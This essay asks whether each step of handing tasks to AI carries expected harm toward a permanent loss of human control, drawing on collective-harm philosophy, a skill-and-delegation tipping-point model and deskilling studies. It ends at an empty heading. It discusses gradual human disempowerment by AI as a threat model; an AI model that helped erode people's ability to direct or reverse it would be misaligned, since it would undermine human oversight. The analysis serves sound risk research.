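# Does each step of delegation to AI carry a share of catastrophe risk?

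## Checking whether there must be a harmful step somewhere

People and institutions hand work over to AI systems a little at a time. A bank lets an AI system answer complaints, or a ministry lets one draft its letters. Each added transfer of a task or decision that people handled before is a delegation step, and someone can usually defend it as harmless. But a long series of such steps might end in a catastrophe, which here means that people permanently lose the practical ability to direct, challenge or reverse what AI systems do.

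One reply to the claim that no single step does harm is the triggering argument, which philosophers have also applied to buying factory-farmed chicken. Most purchases change nothing, but now and then one leads a shop to order many more birds. Delegation may likewise have a threshold, an amount at which one more step brings the catastrophe about. If nobody knows where the threshold lies, any step might be the one that crosses it. Each step then has an expected harm, which is the chance that it causes a harm multiplied by the size of that harm, added up over all the harms it might cause.

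The argument depends on there being a step that makes things worse. Suppose people begin firmly in charge of the AI systems around them and end up unable to direct, challenge or reverse anything those systems do. Most readers will assume, without noticing, that some step left things worse than they were just before it. Some philosophers deny this, and if they are right, the triggering argument has no harmful step to rely on.

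The case they argue over is the harmless torturers, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the version in Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, an electric shock machine has a thousand settings, and a thousand torturers each turn the dial up one notch. At the lowest setting no current flows. Each notch adds so little voltage that the victim cannot tell any setting from the next, but by the thousandth he is in excruciating pain. Every torturer can say that the victim would have suffered just as much without his turn, and it is hard to see which of them is mistaken.

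Someone who defends delegation one step at a time could use this story to argue that no step does harm. After one more task is delegated to an AI system, they could say, nobody can point to anything that people could do yesterday and cannot do today. The step would then have zero expected harm, however terrible the end of the sequence. Appealing to probabilities doesn't answer this argument, because if no single step triggers harm, there is no chance that the next one will. Kagan (2011) defends the triggering argument in *Do I Make a Difference?* and concedes that real cases of this kind would seriously challenge it, but he replies that there are none and could not be any.

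Kagan proves this by contradiction. Suppose the machine has a thousand switches, and its states are numbered by how many are on. In state 0, the victim says he is not in pain. By hypothesis, state 1 feels the same to him, so he must give the same answer there, because a different answer would show that he perceived a difference. The same reasoning applies to each later state, so he must still say he is not in pain in state 1,000. But in that state he receives the full current, is in agony, and says so. Because this is a contradiction, Kagan concludes that at least one state must feel different from the one before it.

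He allows that a single switch might only raise how often the victim reports mild discomfort, from ten times in a hundred to eleven, and does not expect one to take the victim straight from "no pain" to "pain". He also allows that the victim may notice no difference when comparing two neighbouring states directly, and detect it only by comparing each with a third state. For example, state 66 may feel like state 0 while state 67 does not.

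### Why a changed answer is not enough

Nefsky answered Kagan in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). According to Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, her main charge is that Kagan simply dismisses the sorites paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) connects the paradox with vague terms such as "bald" or "heap", which have no clear line between what they cover and what they do not. It seems true that one grain of wheat does not make a heap, and that adding one grain never turns something that is not a heap into one. But applying the second claim repeatedly, which seems to be valid reasoning, leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap either.

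The argument about pain closely parallels the one about heaps. With no switches on, the victim is not in pain. Turning on one more switch never takes him from not being in pain to being in pain. So he is not in pain even with every switch on. Kagan gives an argument of this form and, because the conclusion is absurd, infers that one of the switches must have made a difference. But the same reasoning would imply that some particular grain of wheat turns a non-heap into a heap. People find that incredible, which is why the heap puzzle is a paradox.

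Kagan anticipates the comparison in a footnote. He says the sorites concerns whether a grain can turn a non-heap into a heap, whereas his argument concerns whether an addition can make a perceptible difference, so his proof does not affect the paradox. That is right as far as it goes, but he relies on the victim's answers to establish perceptible differences, and the weak step in his proof is the inference from a changed answer to a changed feeling.

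Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, sides with Nefsky on this. He describes a victim who says at one step that he feels just as he did a step earlier and is not in pain. At the next step the victim again says that he feels just as he did a step earlier, but that he is now in pain. These reports are consistent. On Spiekermann's view, "feels just as bad as" is not transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Colour patches that look the same also seem to lack this property, since a row of them can run from green to orange although no one can tell any patch from the next.

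Nefsky also objects that a victim's answers may not match what he feels. In Hedden's example, tissue damage could change the answers without changing the feeling. Another of Nefsky's objections is that a state that feels different need not feel worse, as the triggering argument requires. In *Self Torture and Group Beneficence* (1997), Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy had tried to make the evidence from reports as good as possible. They let the victim use the machine for as long as he likes, even infinitely long, returning to every setting repeatedly and writing down his best description of the pain each time, so that his errors even out. The long-run record for the lowest setting differs from the record for the highest, so at least two neighbouring settings must have different records. Hedden accepts this but still finds a gap in the argument, because two settings could feel different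 without either being more painful, just as two paintings can look different and be equally beautiful.

Less of this applies to AI than one might expect. Reports matter in the torture case because it is hard to believe that pain can increase without anyone feeling it, but people can be wrong about whether they control an AI system. Officials may believe that they could take a task back after the last person who knew how to do it has retired, or that they have lost a power they still hold. The counterpart of asking "are you in pain?" would be to attempt a reversal, by telling the system to stop or giving the work back to people, and see what happens. So the fact that no one noticed a change is not enough to defend a delegation step, and a survey in which people say one year that they are in charge and some years later that they are not is not enough to refute that defence.

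### Exactly as bad and almost exactly as bad

Hedden's repair does without the reports. He claims that every relation of the form "exactly as F as" is transitive, whatever F may be: exactly as tall as, exactly as painful as, exactly as good as. Now suppose that each state of the torture machine were exactly as painful as the one before. Then state 1 would be exactly as painful as state 0, state 2 exactly as painful as state 1 and hence as state 0, and so on up to state 1,000, which would be exactly as painful as no current at all. It plainly is not. So at least one state differs in painfulness from its predecessor, even if neither the victim nor anybody else can tell which. (The chain has to be finite. Hedden describes a case with infinitely many people and switches in which no single switch can matter, but nobody is going to delegate infinitely many tasks.)

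Hedden's argument avoids the sorites paradox because it concerns how much pain the victim is in, not whether he is in pain. The paradox is compelling because it is very hard to believe that one switch settles whether he is in pain. Hedden instead rejects the premise that each state is exactly as painful as the last. The story of the torturers shows only that each state is almost exactly as painful as the last, and once one distinguishes "exactly" from "almost exactly", there is little temptation to accept the premise.

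One possible objection is that a difference in pain too small for anyone to detect does not count morally. Hedden answers that nobody would define two things as exactly equally hot just because some thermometer gives the same reading for both. He also asks the reader to imagine a creature that feels many degrees of pain but cannot judge its own states. If undetectable differences never mattered, none of that creature's pains would matter more than any other. Spiekermann, who defends the opposite view of perception, concedes a similar point. He says that if a lump of butter is cut in half, the halves will feel equally heavy, but it would be crazy to insist on that ground that they weigh the same. He is broadly sympathetic to using theory and instruments to measure harm, but thinks that anyone who does so must still explain why an act is wrong when no one experiences its effects.

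The argument applies directly to control, where it requires no assumptions about anyone's experience. Suppose that people could reverse a thousand decisions by AI systems at the start if they tried, and none at the end. If no delegation step changed the number of reversible decisions, there would still be a thousand at the end, so at least one step must have lowered it.

A critic might try to define "exactly as much control" more loosely. Larry Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), imagines defining "larger than" so that one person is larger than another if he is heavier or taller. Defined that way, the relation is not transitive, and one could define "exactly as large as" with the same defect, as equal in weight or equal in height. Somebody might likewise say that people have exactly as much control as before if they are as able to direct AI systems as before, or as able to challenge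 them, or as able to reverse what they do. A sequence of steps could then remove all these abilities in turn while each step left people with "exactly as much control". Hedden replies that neither "larger" nor "exactly as large as" works like that in ordinary language, which fits standard linguistic treatments of comparatives. He admits that few more basic premises are available to settle the dispute. For control, at least, the loose definition looks like a trick, because a person who can complain about a decision as freely as last year but can no longer get it reversed has lost some control.

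In *No Free Lunch* (2018), Zach Barnett reaches a conclusion like Hedden's by a different argument. He uses Parfit's drops of water, a counterpart to the torturers case in which people help instead of harm. Ten thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart that will share it among ten thousand thirsty men in the desert, so each pint gives each man about one extra drop. Barnett argues against the claim that a single drop cannot affect how much a thirsty man suffers, which Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson call No Small Improvement in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*. They point out that Barnett relies on a Pareto principle, which ties how good an outcome is to how good it is for each person in it.

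One such argument starts with ten thousand men in a row. The first has no water, the second has one drop, the third has two, and so on up to 9,999. Every man then gets one more drop. If one drop never affects anyone's suffering, nobody is better off, so the outcome is no better. But the row now runs from 1 to 10,000 drops instead of from 0 to 9,999. Apart from who holds which canteen, the only change is that a man with a full pint has replaced a parched man, which is surely better.

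The same reasoning fits delegation. Suppose there are 1,001 stages between an office whose staff can undo anything its AI systems do and an office whose staff can undo nothing, with one office at each stage except the last. Every office then moves one stage further. If no step reduces an office's control, nothing has been lost. Yet the only difference between the new row of offices and the old one is that an office with no control has replaced an office with complete control. Carlson and colleagues note that a defender of No Small Improvement could give up the Pareto principle. They do not think this would save the claim, because they have another argument against it that does not rely on the principle. They also turn Barnett's basic idea into an argument that equal suffering is transitive, which is the part of Hedden's position that matters here.

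### One jump or many small losses

None of this settles how the harm is distributed over the steps. Chappell argues in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that in cases like these, either many of the acts must each make things a little worse, or a few acts must trigger large changes. Harm that builds up little by little, as in the first case, is called graded harm. It has no threshold, and whether an act causes it does not depend on luck.

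Chappell directs this against Nefsky's treatment of overfishing. In Nefsky's example, every angler in a village takes one fish too many and the stock loses its ability to replenish itself. Nefsky suggests that there may be no precise point at which a healthy stock becomes unhealthy, and hence no fish whose removal triggers the loss. Chappell replies that only the label "healthy" is vague, since the fish will have some definite number of offspring. Even when it is unclear whether the stock counts as healthy, each fish taken (or each few fish) still makes replenishment a bit worse.

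Another of Nefsky's examples matters more for AI, because large failures tend to come with an outside shock. A machine displays charge only in whole kilovolts, and someone raises the input a nanovolt at a time. Near the boundary, mechanical and environmental noise affects when the display changes. Nefsky infers that we cannot say the display would have stayed the same without the last nanovolt. Chappell agrees but denies that anything follows from this. He argues that if we hold the noise at that moment fixed, there is still a lowest input at which the display changes, and one nanovolt less would not have changed it. The increment that mattered may have come before the display changed. Similarly, suppose a cyberattack one day forces a country to run its power grid without its AI systems, and the country fails. The last delegation step before the attack need not have made the difference. But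 given that attack on that day, there is some amount of delegation at which the country would fail, and with one step less it would cope.

Chappell says that the two shapes have much the same expected value. Suppose a thousand steps destroy a thousand units of control in total. The whole loss might fall on one step, on a hundred steps at ten units each, or on all of them at one unit each. In every case the average loss per step is one unit, so a person who has no idea where in the sequence her step falls should expect to destroy one unit. Some steps may add control, as when an office adopts a tool that catches errors by its other AI systems, but the gains and losses must still sum to the total. Claiming both a certain small loss from each step and an additional chance of the entire loss would count the same harm twice.

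In a later survey, which Chappell discusses in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky also doubts that expected value helps much when an act has only an extremely small chance of making a difference, or a chance of making only a very tiny one. Her doubt bears on how much a step matters, but not on whether the harm exists, and even a very small part of humanity's say over its AI systems could be a lot to lose.

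### Neighbouring outcomes that are on a par

Hedden points out a gap in his own argument. He has shown that some state is not exactly as good as its predecessor, but not that it is worse. The two may be on a par, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. For example, a philosophy job and a journalism job might be on a par. Adding a hundred dollars to the philosophy salary makes that job better than it was, but it may still be neither better nor worse than the journalism job. If the two jobs had been exactly equal, the extra money would have made the philosophy job better.

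This allows a sequence of outcomes to end terribly without any step making things worse. Hedden alters the torture machine so that each switch raises the intensity of the pain and also changes its kind, from throbbing to burning and back. Throbbing pain of intensity 1 gives way to burning pain of intensity 2, then to throbbing pain of intensity 3. Suppose the two kinds of pain can't be compared exactly, so that a burning pain is on a par with a throbbing pain one degree weaker or stronger. Then no state is worse than the one before it, but every state is worse than the one two places back, and the last is dreadful.

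The original torturers case does not have this structure, because the pain in it changes only in strength. Hedden thinks climate change may have it, and delegation is at least as good a candidate. Suppose a tax office lets an AI system decide on refunds. The officials gradually lose the practice they would need to take the work back, but the system records a reason for each refusal, so taxpayers can contest decisions they could not have contested before. Nobody can say exactly how much extra ability to contest decisions would make up for a given loss of the ability to take the work back.

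The definition of the catastrophe limits how far parity can go in this case. If the sequence ends with people having no power to direct, challenge or reverse, then they still had some of at least one of these powers before the last step that changed any of them, and none afterward. That step took away control and gave none in return, so it made things strictly worse with respect to control. Parity therefore can't rule out at least one harmful step. But that step may have been trivial, removing only the little control that remained, while all the damage that mattered came earlier, in trades that no one could rank.

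For those earlier steps, Hedden uses a decision rule called Prospectism. An incomplete ranking of outcomes can be completed in many ways, each of which keeps the existing rankings and stipulates, for any two outcomes on a par, that one is better or that they are equal. Prospectism permits an act only if, on at least one of these completions, no alternative has a higher expected value.

Now let *n* people each face a switch on the altered machine, and let one of them be completely uncertain how many of the others will flip theirs, so that every number from 0 to *n* − 1 has probability 1/*n*. Write O₀ for the outcome in which nobody flips, Oₙ for the outcome in which everybody does, and V for the values that some completion assigns. If she refrains, the possible outcomes run from O₀ to Oₙ₋₁, each with probability 1/*n*. If she flips, they run from O₁ to Oₙ, again with probability 1/*n* each.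 Everything in the middle appears on both sides and cancels:

EV(refrain) − EV(flip) = (1/*n*) × (V(O₀) − V(Oₙ))

The first outcome is better than the last, so every completion must give it the higher value, and the difference is positive on all of them. Under prospectism, she may not flip, even though she knows that flipping cannot produce a worse outcome than refraining would have.

That last feature is the chief objection to the rule, as Hedden acknowledges. Miriam Schoenfield defends a rival principle on which someone who is certain that neither option will bring about more value than the other may choose either, which makes flipping permissible. They disagree over whether to compare the two acts case by case, for each number of others who might flip, or to compare the whole spread of chances that each act brings. There is a good argument for comparing the whole spread. For any given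 outcome, refraining gives at least as high a chance as flipping of doing at least that well, and for some outcomes it gives a higher chance. It would be strange to be indifferent between two such gambles. Hedden does not claim to have settled the matter, and his conclusion depends on Prospectism or something close to it.

This verdict also depends on the woman at the switch not knowing how many others will flip. If she knew exactly, under Prospectism she could permissibly flip. If she has partial knowledge, the verdict depends on her exact probabilities and on how much parity there is. The share of 1/*n* applies to complete uncertainty, and Hedden does not claim that it holds in every real case.

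### What "people have lost control" refers to

The phrase "people have lost control" is vague in the way "heap" is. A historian who tried to date the loss would find a stretch of years in which it was neither clearly true nor clearly false that people had lost control, and she would be right not to pick an exact day. Defenders of individual steps of delegation may argue that no step did the damage, because no step took people from having control to having lost it.

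Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, replies that there is a sharp line after all. He argues that the best theories of vagueness all entail a threshold in cases of collective harm. On the epistemic view, a vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can know. On supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. Every such way puts the boundary somewhere, so "some step crossed it" is true even though we can't truly say of any particular step that it was the one. Gunnemyr therefore thinks Nefsky exposed real faults in Kagan's argument without showing that his conclusion is false. But he adds that such a threshold need not be perceptible, so anyone who thinks only perceptible differences matter can dismiss it.

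For the reason already given, the imperceptibility of each step doesn't undermine the triggering argument when it is applied to control. A different weakness is that the point where a phrase begins to apply may not mark any important change in the world. Suppose that people's power over AI systems declines evenly over a thousand steps and that the phrase "lost control" begins to apply at step 700. Step 700 then reduces people's power exactly as much as steps 699 and 701 do. Multiplying the chance of taking step 700 by the size of the entire catastrophe would attribute the combined effect of a thousand steps to one. The harm in the triggering argument has to be a loss in the underlying quantity, namely how much people can still change.

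Nefsky's best case against the view that the quantity matters, rather than the phrase, is about fairness. Two poor communities have an equal claim to a large supply of water, and the fair thing is to split it approximately evenly. A few drops either way do not make the division less fair in any sense that people should care about. A commenter on Chappell's post argued similarly that only rough equality matters. Someone could likewise argue that people need only roughly enough control over AI, and that counting the decisions they can reverse is pedantry. Chappell answers that fairness may itself come in degrees, with every drop of inequality making the division very slightly less fair. Hedden answers that "exactly as fair as" is also transitive, so a chain of drops cannot lead from a fair division to a grossly unfair one unless some drop changes how fair it is.

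There is room for doubt about water, but much less about control, because the uses of control are concrete. Two societies might both count as having lost control of their AI systems, though people in one can still get a hospital's power turned back on and people in the other cannot. Nobody would be indifferent between them just because the same phrase describes both. Hedden needs only the claim that other things matter too, so he can allow that the vague fact of whether a society has lost control matters somewhat.

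So a defender of single steps cannot rely on the vagueness of a phrase, or on the fact that nobody notices any one step. If delegation does end in the catastrophe, at least one step reduced what people could still change, whether the reduction came all at once or through a great many small losses. Most steps may still have caused no such loss, and some of those that did may have been trade-offs on which no overall verdict is possible. The case against those trade-offs depends on Prospectism and on how little the person taking the step knew.

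## Checking whether delegation to AI has a threshold

If a series of steps ends in the loss of control, some step must take control away. But the harm may still grow gradually, with no step mattering much more than those next to it. A threshold requires feedback, in which one loss leads to another until the decline continues on its own.

Suppose a hospital sets off such feedback by letting an AI system read its easier X-rays. The radiologists get less practice and become slightly worse, so the AI looks better by comparison, and the hospital gives it more of the work. Trainees then have fewer cases to learn from and fewer good teachers. If the hospital keeps enough work in human hands, practice makes up for forgetting and the process stops. If it keeps too little, skill falls until nobody on the staff could take the work back. Giving the AI one more task might be enough to move the hospital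 from the first outcome to the second. Whether delegation to AI really works like this is an open question. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that Kulveit and colleagues, who described gradual disempowerment by AI in 2025, list finding such tipping points as a research priority.

### A model of skill and delegation

The most explicit case for a tipping point comes from three electrical engineers. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model a population with two quantities that change over time: *H*, people's skill, and *D*, the share of tasks they delegate to AI. Both run from 0 to 1. A third number, *K*, is the capability of the AI on the same scale as human skill. If everyone delegates to the same extent, the equations are:

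d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

In the skill equation, people learn at a rate α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves. They learn more slowly as they approach mastery, and they forget at a rate β, in proportion to how much they delegate. In the delegation equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The last term is social pressure of strength δ, which can only increase delegation.

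The factor *H* + ε makes learning depend on the skill people already have, just as nobody can learn calculus without algebra. The constant ε, set to 0.01, stands for what people can relearn from scratch through education. The product (*H* + ε)(1 − *H*) falls from 0.255 at *H* = 0.5 to 0.01 at *H* = 0, so learning is about 25 times slower at *H* = 0, even if people take back every task.

The model has two stable states. In the first, people are fully skilled and delegate nothing. If they start delegating a little, they stop again as long as *K* is below 1, because the AI is worse than they are. In the second, people have no skill and delegate everything. If they take back a few tasks, they soon hand them over again, because the AI is far better than they are. A boundary separates the populations that return to full skill from those that become fully dependent on the AI.

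A delegation step can carry people across that boundary, so the model does contain a threshold of the kind the triggering argument needs. For fully skilled people (*H* = 1), delegation grows whenever δ*D* is greater than γ(1 − *K*), which gives the threshold's approximate location. Park and colleagues give γ and δ the same baseline value, so this happens whenever *D* is greater than 1 − *K*. With *K* at 0.85, people who delegate more than 15 percent of their tasks will delegate even more, because social pressure outweighs their advantage over the AI. Their skill then starts to fall, which makes the AI still more attractive. With *K* at 0.96, the figure is 4 percent.

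The catastrophe also has to be permanent, and the model supports this less than the paper claims. The paper says that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, and its supplement says going from no skill to half skill takes about 2,000 time units. That figure ignores that learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the paper's equation with its own values (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and no delegation) gives about 92 units, and one of its sensitivity tests gives a recovery time of 78. At the baseline forgetting rate of 0.03, skill falls from 1 to 0.01 in about 154 units of full delegation and rises from 0 to 0.99 in about 182 units of practice without AI. So people in this model can relearn nearly as fast as they forgot. They stay dependent because the AI is still available and better than they are, and they keep choosing it.

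### Where the critical value of 0.85 comes from

Park and colleagues' main result is a critical level of AI capability, *K*, not a critical amount of delegation. They simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, ran the simulation 50 times at each of 50 values of *K*, and averaged the skill that remained at the end. Average skill stays above 0.80 when *K* is below 0.80, then falls to 0.594 at *K* = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They define the critical value as the point where skill falls most steeply and put it at about 0.85. Varying the other parameters moves it between roughly 0.82 and 0.92.

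The equations have no break at 0.85. The state of full skill stays stable until *K* reaches 1, as the main text acknowledges (a passage in the supplement says otherwise). The engineers attribute the gap to random fluctuations in the simulation, which push people over the boundary early. But the starting point matters at least as much. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their tasks. At *K* = 0.85 the AI is already better than they are, and in the printed equations they slide into dependence even without randomness. When Park and colleagues start the equations at a skill of 0.95 with 2 percent of tasks delegated, skill stays near 1 for every *K* below 1. The simulation also has a parameter for the AI's scope, the share of tasks it can do, which shifts the critical value but does not appear in the printed equations. So 0.85 is not a fixed property of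 AI that would hold for every population.

To compare real systems with this figure, they divide an AI model's score on a test by the score of human experts, cap the ratio at 1, and average the ratios over four tests: a broad set of academic questions, a set of programming problems, the US medical licensing exam and the bar exam. GPT-3.5 scores 0.57. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 0.86, or 0.83 on a less generous reading of its bar exam result. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scores 0.96. They add that test scores may overstate competence at real work.

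On these numbers, the world reached the critical value more than three years ago because a company released a better AI model, not because a hospital or ministry delegated one more task. If that were right, the triggering argument would apply less to steps taken since. Another step would speed up a move into dependence that was already under way, but would not cause it. Because the length of the model's time steps isn't fixed, the absence of a visible collapse since 2023 doesn't refute the model, and neither would the absence of one by any later date.

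### What the studies of lost skill measured

The model does draw on data. Park and colleagues estimate the forgetting rate from four findings about people who had relied on a tool. Students scored 17 percent lower after four sessions with GPT-4, and endoscopists' detection rate fell by 21 percent after 12 weeks with AI. Drivers using satellite navigation lost perhaps 30 percent of their spatial memory over 36 months. Among airline pilots, 38 percent failed basic tests of situational awareness after careers of about 240 months with autopilots. The estimate in each case is:

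β = −ln(1 − loss) / time

For the students this gives −ln(0.83)/4, or about 0.047 per session. But this is the formula for exponential decay at a constant level of delegation, and it contains no threshold. Each estimate also uses one observation to fix one parameter, so the formula would have fitted any loss. Some inputs are rough too. The loss for drivers is interpreted from a correlation of −0.68, and the figure for pilots comes from reading "38 percent of them failed" as "their skill fell by 38 percent".

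Park and colleagues' largest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international school tests, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6 percent of the variation in 102 scores. However, they fitted only the skill equation and used each country's internet adoption as its level of delegation. The threshold arises from the interaction between skill and delegation, so fitting the model without the delegation equation did not test it. They say that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the predicted threshold, and that readers should treat the critical value as a hypothesis.

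Even the decay rates are less certain than that suggests. The 17 percent figure for students comes from Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), a field experiment in high school mathematics. As *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* recounts, students with unrestricted access to a tutor built on GPT-4 did better while practising, but scored 17 percent lower than a control group on a later exam without it. These students were still learning the material, so they may have learned less rather than forgotten what they knew. Another version of the tutor gave hints without answers and largely avoided the harm. Park and colleagues see preliminary support for a threshold in this, but a gradual process would produce the same result, since students who delegated less would lose less.

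Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who were already skilled at finding adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the live video. At four centres in Poland, the researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. Nineteen experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the study was not randomised, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the season, a general trend or a different mix of patients could also explain the drop.

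A prospective trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 colonoscopies. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The researchers counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3 percent of cases before, 26.7 percent with the AI and 27.2 percent after. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with the AI, then to 36.3 percent after. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, that final rate was not significantly different from the first. The trial could have missed a modest loss, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.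 A journal comment on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that the field evidence for deskilling by AI consists of one contested observational study, an analogy from aviation and some small or correlational findings. Experiments give firmer evidence of some loss. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) presents randomised trials in which using AI made people worse at working alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and people who put more independent effort into the puzzles gained more skill. These results are a reason to expect some harm from delegation,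 but a loss that depends on how much effort people put in is what we would expect if there were no threshold.

### Thresholds for institutions and for individuals

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", a point beyond which institutions can no longer rebuild lost human capacity by normal means. In Sahoo's model, an institution that delegates every decision loses 8 percent of its capacity each year, plus another 9 percent if what remains goes unused. Capacity therefore declines smoothly, and the paper never specifies what level counts as the threshold. Institutions in the model reach it after 15 to 20 years, or 8 to 50 with other parameters, but these estimates mean little unless that level is specified. The equation also has no term for capacity growth, so institutions cannot recover lost capacity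 even before they reach the threshold. Sahoo acknowledges that a smooth model cannot capture sudden collapse.

The verbal argument is better than the model. The more expertise an institution has lost, the more it costs to rebuild, while the AI systems keep improving. At some point rebuilding no longer looks worth the money, and the institution stops trying. Because rebuilding is a yes-or-no decision, a gradual loss can end in a sudden change. But a later government can reverse a spending decision, particularly after a scandal. Sahoo's evidence is that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover with the economy. This shows that governments may fail to rebuild, though the case isn't about AI.

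*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "surrender threshold" for individuals. A person's unaided performance would hold up fairly well until the total amount they had delegated reached this threshold, then deteriorate sharply. A threshold in the amount delegated is closer to what the triggering argument requires than a threshold in AI capability. The paper proposes that the amount differs between people and between fields, and that experts should take longer to reach it in their own field. It cites the work of Park and colleagues as consistent with its proposal, but both thresholds are untested, so the two proposals don't confirm each other.

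Their proposal has the merit of being testable. They say there would be no surrender threshold if unaided performance declined in a straight line across the whole range of delegation. They also warn against testing this with group averages, because people whose performance drops sharply at different points can produce an average that declines smoothly. Researchers therefore have to look for the drop in each person separately.

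That warning also limits the support that the surrender threshold gives the triggering argument. If a million clerks each lose a skill abruptly, but at different times, their country's stock of skill declines smoothly. The step that pushes one clerk past the threshold removes only that clerk's skill and leaves the country's control over AI almost unchanged. A whole society would lose a skill suddenly only if many people reached their thresholds together, or if one person's loss led to another's. Margondai and colleagues also accept that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. They worry that a pilot or a doctor has no time to relearn in an emergency, which is serious but is not a permanent loss.

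These proposals mostly assume that people go along with what is happening to them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this objection to gradual scenarios in general, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that they include only feedback that makes the risks worse and leave out social mechanisms of resistance, such as strikes, political movements, regulation and resentment at being pressured. Textile workers in England smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI. Jedlička says that once such mechanisms are included, the path may branch, reverse or jump.

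The objection applies well to the model of Park and colleagues, because nothing in their delegation equation reduces delegation once the AI is better than people. In their simulations with *K* at 0.9, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI raises the skill that remains from 0.159 to 0.305, and requiring 40 percent raises it to 0.528. Regular AI outages also help and raise the critical value. So a loop in which delegation leads to more delegation is not enough to establish a fixed point of no return. There could still be a threshold, however. Jedlička grants that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and he expects that conflict over AI could itself change a society abruptly.

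### How to tell a threshold from a gradual loss

A good test would assign people to several levels of delegation, keep them there for years, and regularly measure how well each person works without AI. A threshold would show up as skill that holds up for a long time as delegation grows and then drops. Finding that skill doesn't decline in a straight line would not be enough to establish a threshold, because exponential forgetting, which is steep at first and then levels off, has no threshold either.

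Taking the AI away again would be even more informative. If the loss of skill is gradual, skill should recover as people resume practice, but if they have passed a tipping point, it should stay low even when delegation returns to a previously safe level. Park and colleagues give this as one of two tests of their model; the other is a sudden drop in skill as AI improves. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial had the right design, with phases before and after AI use, but it found no loss of skill, so it could not test recovery, and it covered only one narrow task.

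A threshold may also be detectable before it is crossed, because systems near a tipping point often take longer to recover from small disturbances. Park and colleagues suggest monitoring human skills for this slowdown. A company could record how long its staff take to return to normal work after each AI outage. If that time kept growing, the company might be close to a threshold even if its average results looked fine.

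This evidence concerns skill, but the catastrophe is a loss of control. A benefits agency may have nobody left who can assess a claim by hand, yet still be able to stop its AI system, hire people or switch to another supplier. Another agency may have excellent assessors but no legal power to overrule the system. To find a threshold in control, researchers would have to try reversing delegation at different levels and record whether it worked, how long it took and what it cost. None of the studies described here did that. A threshold in control is possible, and there is a plausible mechanism for it, but nobody has observed one.

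### The expected harm of a step without a threshold

If there is no threshold, the triggering argument no longer applies, but the expected harm of a step does not disappear. In general, a step can do harm in two ways:

expected harm = *g* + *h* × *J*

Here *g* is the harm from the control that the step is certain to remove, and *J* is the further harm if the step crosses the threshold. The hazard, *h*, is the chance that the step crosses it, given that no earlier step has. Suppose full control is worth 100 units, and a step is certain to remove 0.2 units, leaving people with 60. If the step also has a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering the loss of those 60, its expected harm is 0.2 + 0.03 = 0.23 units. *J* covers only the control that remains after the step, so no loss is counted twice. If all harm is graded, *h* is zero and the expected harm is just *g*.

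Whether the harm has a threshold affects how someone can defend a step of delegation. If there is a threshold and she knows it is far away, she can say that her step almost certainly does no harm. If the harm is graded, she can't say that, because even early steps do some harm. But nobody can accuse her of risking the entire catastrophe, because no single step could bring it about.

The harm also depends on how long the loss lasts. If people can regain a skill by practising, a step they undo after a year reduces their control only for that year, and *g* should be correspondingly small. A gradual, reversible loss becomes permanent only if people never take the tasks back, so some of the harm is due to later decisions to leave those tasks with AI.

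Equal losses of skill can also do unequal harm. Suppose ten engineers know how to restart a power grid without AI, and they retire one at a time. The first retirement does very little harm. The tenth does far more than any of the others because it leaves nobody who can restart the grid without AI, even though the number of skilled engineers fell at a steady rate and no feedback was involved.

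## Estimating the chance that one step crosses the threshold

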